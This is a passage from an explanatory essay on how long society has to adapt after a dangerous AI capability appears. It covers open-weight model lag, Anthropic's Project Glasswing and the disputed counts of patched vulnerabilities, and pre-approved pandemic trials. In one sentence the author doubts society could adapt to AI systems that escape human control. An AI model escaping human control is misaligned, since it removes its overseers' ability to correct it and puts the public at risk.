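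Her reason is that training the best model of the day gets more expensive each year, but matching an earlier model's abilities rapidly gets cheaper. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can monitor the most advanced models by concentrating on a few companies with enormous computers, but to stop everyone from getting help with engineering smallpox, it would have to monitor more and more ordinary computers, with less and less success.

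She would use the delay to make society harder to hurt, for example by training power grid operators or stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. To get more time, she suggests that developers postpone the wide release of a capability, or that researchers forecast it sooner so that preparations start before any model has it. Tests of whether models help novices make biological weapons can provide such a forecast.

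The buffer ends at different times for different people. A group with access to powerful computers can use a new open-weight model as soon as it appears. Epoch AI estimates that these models lagged the leading model by about four months on average from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This test favored the open models, and a stricter one gave a lag of six months.

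The real lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and leading companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, estimate this lag at about eight months, based on past trends.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. If open-weight models lag by four to eight months, they would reach the same general level between August and December, though general ability is only a rough guide to hacking skill.

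Another company can end the buffer sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Epoch AI reports that sceptics consider GPT-5.5 about equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, and point out that no catastrophe followed. OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on its own computers, where it can block dangerous requests, so this release probably shortened defenders' head start less than the release of an open-weight model of the same ability would have.

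Even four months is short in software security. People who find a flaw usually give the software's owner 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. If a flaw were found at the start of the buffer and the owner took all 90 days to fix it, the owner would have about a month left to get customers to install the fix.

Toner doubts that adaptation will be enough if AI advances very quickly. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no time to adapt. She limits her argument to people misusing AI and is much less confident that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

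### What people can prepare in advance

If the buffer lasts only months, much of the work has to be done before it begins. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, discusses how to speed up AI applications that reduce catastrophic risks, such as tools for forecasting, negotiation, information security and detecting new diseases.

They expect companies to build most valuable applications soon after these become possible, so extra effort might make a profitable one arrive only weeks or months earlier. Applications with few paying customers could arrive years earlier. Even a few weeks could matter if a protective capability then arrives before the dangerous one it is meant to counter.

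Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest preparing several things that an application needs besides a good model:

- Data and tests. Researchers can collect examples of good and bad work in a field, and agree on how to score an AI system's performance.
- Interfaces. Developers can build the screens, privacy protections and connections to other software that users will need.
- Buyers. Institutions can get ready to adopt a tool, and its makers can earn their trust.
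- Computing power. Advocates can persuade AI companies and governments to reserve some of it for protective work.

One organisation can do most of this without waiting for others to agree, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually requires wide agreement.

Some of this preparation will be wasted. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that AI systems change fast enough to make such work irrelevant, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. The most vulnerable work is scaffolding, the software and instructions that developers build around a particular model to get more out of it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer good datasets, which many kinds of model can use, and projects that will be useful soon. They would still build scaffolding for a critical period, even if the next model made it unnecessary.

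In the earlier cases, general powers and procedures outlasted safeguards designed for one product, and preparations for protective uses of AI fit that pattern. A hospital that keeps an accurate list of its devices and software can use it with any future model that looks for security flaws, but instructions for working around one model's weaknesses may be useless by the time the hospital approves them.

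### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start with a new AI capability. Anthropic announced it on 7 April together with Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Eleven other organisations joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and some had already been using the model for weeks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access.

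Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change. Companies depend on it heavily, but volunteers maintain much of it.

The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The developers of both projects had fixed the flaws before the announcement.

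By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic then widened access in stages. CyberScoop reported in June that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in 15 countries. In August, Anthropic put a successor, Claude Mythos 5, into its security product and created a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October, it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme that has three levels of access and accepts applications from other security teams.

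### How many of the flaws people have fixed

Anthropic scans open-source projects itself and publishes the totals. It also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The figures in this table come from Anthropic (2026) and run to 2 November.

| Open-source findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
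| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security data company VulnCheck calculates that people have fixed about 0.6 per cent of the possible flaws Claude found. He also found that the number marked fixed had risen by only 15 since September, while Claude had identified nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

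This comparison makes the results look worse than they are. The first figure counts every flaw Claude suspected, before anyone checked them, and maintainers can't fix flaws that Anthropic hasn't reported to them. The last figure leaves out 412 flaws that maintainers have patched but the ledger doesn't mark as fixed. Maintainers have patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, up from 6 per cent in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reports.

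Repairs also continued in the autumn. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, so maintainers had produced about 200 more over the period in which he counted 15.

Garrity also points out that duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. He had warned that if findings waited too long, other people would discover the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that Anthropic had already listed under another entry. The increase therefore shows that Anthropic kept poor records, and is little evidence of whether outsiders found the flaws first.

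Even on the more favourable figures, repairs are far too slow. Maintainers patched 532 flaws between 22 May and 2 November, or about three a day, leaving 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch. At that rate the backlog would take nearly four years to clear, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The true time may be shorter, because some of those reports are probably mistaken and some maintainers make repairs without announcing them, but even half that time would be several times the adaptation buffer. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have.

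These disputes concern a small part of Glasswing. Cornelißen (2026) objects in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck cannot see the vulnerabilities that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's open-source scanning had found 5,500 by October, about 4 per cent of the combined total.

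The larger number is much harder to check. It comes from a survey of some of the partners and counts flaws they found, whether or not they fixed them.

Public records offer some independent evidence. Companies usually disclose a flaw in their own product when a fix is ready, so the surge in serious disclosures by 21 organisations in June suggests that many of them were fixing more flaws than before. Epoch AI (2026) points out that OpenAI had started a similar effort by then, so Glasswing may not account for the whole increase. Organisations also differ in what they report. In 2024, for example, Linux began filing separate records for thousands of bug fixes (Epoch AI, 2026).

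VulnCheck found only 442 published vulnerabilities that credited Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, but a company that uses Claude on its own code doesn't have to mention it. Attackers had exploited two of the 442. Garrity takes this low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws in time, so it doesn't help much in deciding between the two explanations.

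Both sides have something to sell. VulnCheck's business is data on vulnerabilities, and Anthropic benefits if customers believe that its models are unusually powerful.

### Why access was not enough

Companies patched their own software much faster than volunteers patched open-source projects. Anthropic reported in May that businesses using its security product with an ordinary model, Claude Opus 4.7, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A business can assign staff to fix its code immediately, while open-source fixes usually have to wait until an unpaid maintainer has time.

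Anthropic gave other reasons for the low number, including that many reports were still within the 90-day period. But it also accepted that it was adding to the workload of overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. It had planned little for this, originally budgeting $100 million for running the model and $4 million for the organisations that support maintainers.

Checking reports takes people too. Anthropic pays outside firms to do it, but they have reviewed only about 17 per cent of the findings. Anthropic therefore began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to take them, and these now make up 63 per cent of all its reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes the results for Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Stenberg received 45 reports.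 Of the 34 he has made public, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still undecided.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller search for vulnerabilities and checks every finding before he reports it. Project owners have fixed 80 per cent of his 120 findings. He sent each project an average of eight findings, and Anthropic has sent about seven and a half, so the number of reports per project may not by itself explain the difference in fix rates. However, he may have chosen projects with more responsive owners, and he has an interest in his own method looking good.

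Ee and Kraprayoon foresaw part of this. In May 2025 they proposed that AI developers give early access to a small coalition of organisations that protect everyone else. They named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which all joined Glasswing 11 months later. After Glasswing began, they warned that access alone would waste the head start. They compared this to China's long Covid-19 lockdowns, which gave the government time that it did not use to vaccinate enough elderly people.

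One proposal is for governments to pay for three kinds of work. The first is triage, or deciding whom to help first, such as the operators of water and electricity systems. The second is having developers turn a general model into tools that suit a particular workplace. An American health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital equipment, and one of its teams is building a digital copy of a hospital to test them in. The third is sending engineers to work alongside staff at hospitals, ports and utilities that cannot compete with banks for security experts.

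A government could have started nearly all of this before it knew what Mythos Preview could do. It needed to predict only that some model would soon find flaws faster than people could repair them. The federal government's experience with AI shows that hiring and training are slow, and Ee and Kraprayoon expect security specialists to take years to train. A government that waits until the capability appears will probably have few new specialists when the buffer ends.

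### Clinical trials approved before the pandemic

Medical researchers have more experience of preparing for emergencies whose details they cannot know, but they have often started too late. The World Health Organization announced the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but a trial of ZMapp, the most promising treatment, began only about a year later, when cases were falling. It enrolled 72 of a planned 200 patients. Of those given ZMapp, 22 per cent died, compared with 37 per cent of those not given it, but the trial was too small to show that the drug caused the difference.

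After the influenza pandemic of 2009, several groups of researchers tried to have studies ready for the next one. ISARIC, an international network, wrote a general protocol for collecting information and samples from patients with any severe new infection, which a British ethics committee approved in 2013. Intensive care doctors designed REMAP-CAP, a trial that compares several treatments for pneumonia at once and can add or drop them as it goes. It began enrolling patients with ordinary pneumonia in 2016, and its protocol included a plan for a pandemic.

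| Study | State of preparation | First Covid-19 patient | Main early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISARIC study in Britain | Approved in 2013 | 6 February 2020 | May 2020: description of 20,133 hospital patients |
| Remdesivir trial in Wuhan | New | 6 February 2020 | April 2020: inconclusive, with 237 of 453 planned patients |
| REMAP-CAP | Running since 2016 | 9 March 2020 | January 2021: two arthritis drugs reduced deaths in intensive care |
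| RECOVERY | New, drafted from 10 March 2020 | 19 March 2020 | June 2020: dexamethasone reduced deaths |

The British researchers activated the ISARIC protocol on 17 January 2020, two weeks before the UK confirmed its first cases. By 19 April they had data from 208 hospitals, which showed, for example, that obese patients were more likely to die. The study was observational, so it could describe the disease but not test a treatment.

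REMAP-CAP enrolled its first Covid-19 patient two days before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. The doctors had to write new sections for new drugs, but the hospitals, the statistical methods and the procedure for assigning treatments were already in place. Among patients in intensive care, 27 per cent of those given an arthritis drug died in hospital, compared with 36 per cent of those who were not.

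RECOVERY, a British trial, was the most successful of the four even though it had no protocol prepared in advance. Its researchers enrolled their first patient nine days after first drafting the protocol. In June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from 41 to 29 per cent. REMAP-CAP had started sooner and was testing a similar steroid, but it had only about 400 patients in that comparison when the RECOVERY result made it unethical to continue.

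RECOVERY was simple enough for busy doctors to join, and it could draw on Britain's existing national health service, research nurses in most large hospitals and officials who could approve a trial in days. Most new trials had no such support. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration later found that only about 5 per cent of the treatment groups in Covid-19 trials were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer.

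British researchers had also prepared a trial of dexamethasone for pandemic influenza and put it on hold until it was needed. They could not simply start it for a different virus, which is the kind of waste that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect. But Wei Shen Lim, who had led the trial, became one of the leaders of RECOVERY, where what he had learned from preparing it was still useful.

A ready protocol seems to have saved days or weeks, but a working research system mattered more. People often forget emergency plans or stop paying for them in quiet years. REMAP-CAP avoided this problem because its staff were treating and studying ordinary pneumonia the whole time. The closest equivalent in software would be paid teams who repair ordinary flaws every week and can take on more when a new model arrives. Anthropic's warning came with an advantage doctors lacked in 2020, because a developer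 can test a capability before anyone outside has it.

### The costs of a head start

Restricting a model to defenders delays its benefits for everyone else. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but a bank outside Glasswing could not have used it for that. When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, it wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built yet. Defenders without access had to rely on weaker models or on repairs by others.

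The first partners were mostly large American companies that already had good security teams. One reason to choose them was that a repair to Windows or Linux protects far more people than a repair to one hospital's software. In June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. But the organisations least able to protect themselves were among the least likely to be invited.

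The programme that replaced Glasswing in October is open to more people, but independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply only for the most restricted level, while organisations that use Anthropic's business products can apply for any. In one test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 security tasks, its safeguards blocked 46 at the most restricted level and none at the next, less restricted level. Maintainers may never need to do many of those tasks, and the restrictions exist because anyone can claim to be a defender.

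A head start also depends heavily on the developer's judgement. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, chose who could use it and reported how well the programme had worked. If Anthropic had underestimated the model's dangers, attackers could have used it as soon as everyone else. If it overestimated them, it kept a useful product from people for months and gained publicity from the warning. Few outsiders could test the model to check Anthropic's judgement.

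Some of Anthropic's claims can be checked. For each flaw in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description, before it reveals what the flaw is. Once the details are public, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that Anthropic has not changed them. The 129,000 flaws that its partners reported in the survey have no such record. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work of this kind. That body could ask the partners how many of those flaws they have repaired, a number that neither Anthropic nor VulnCheck has published.
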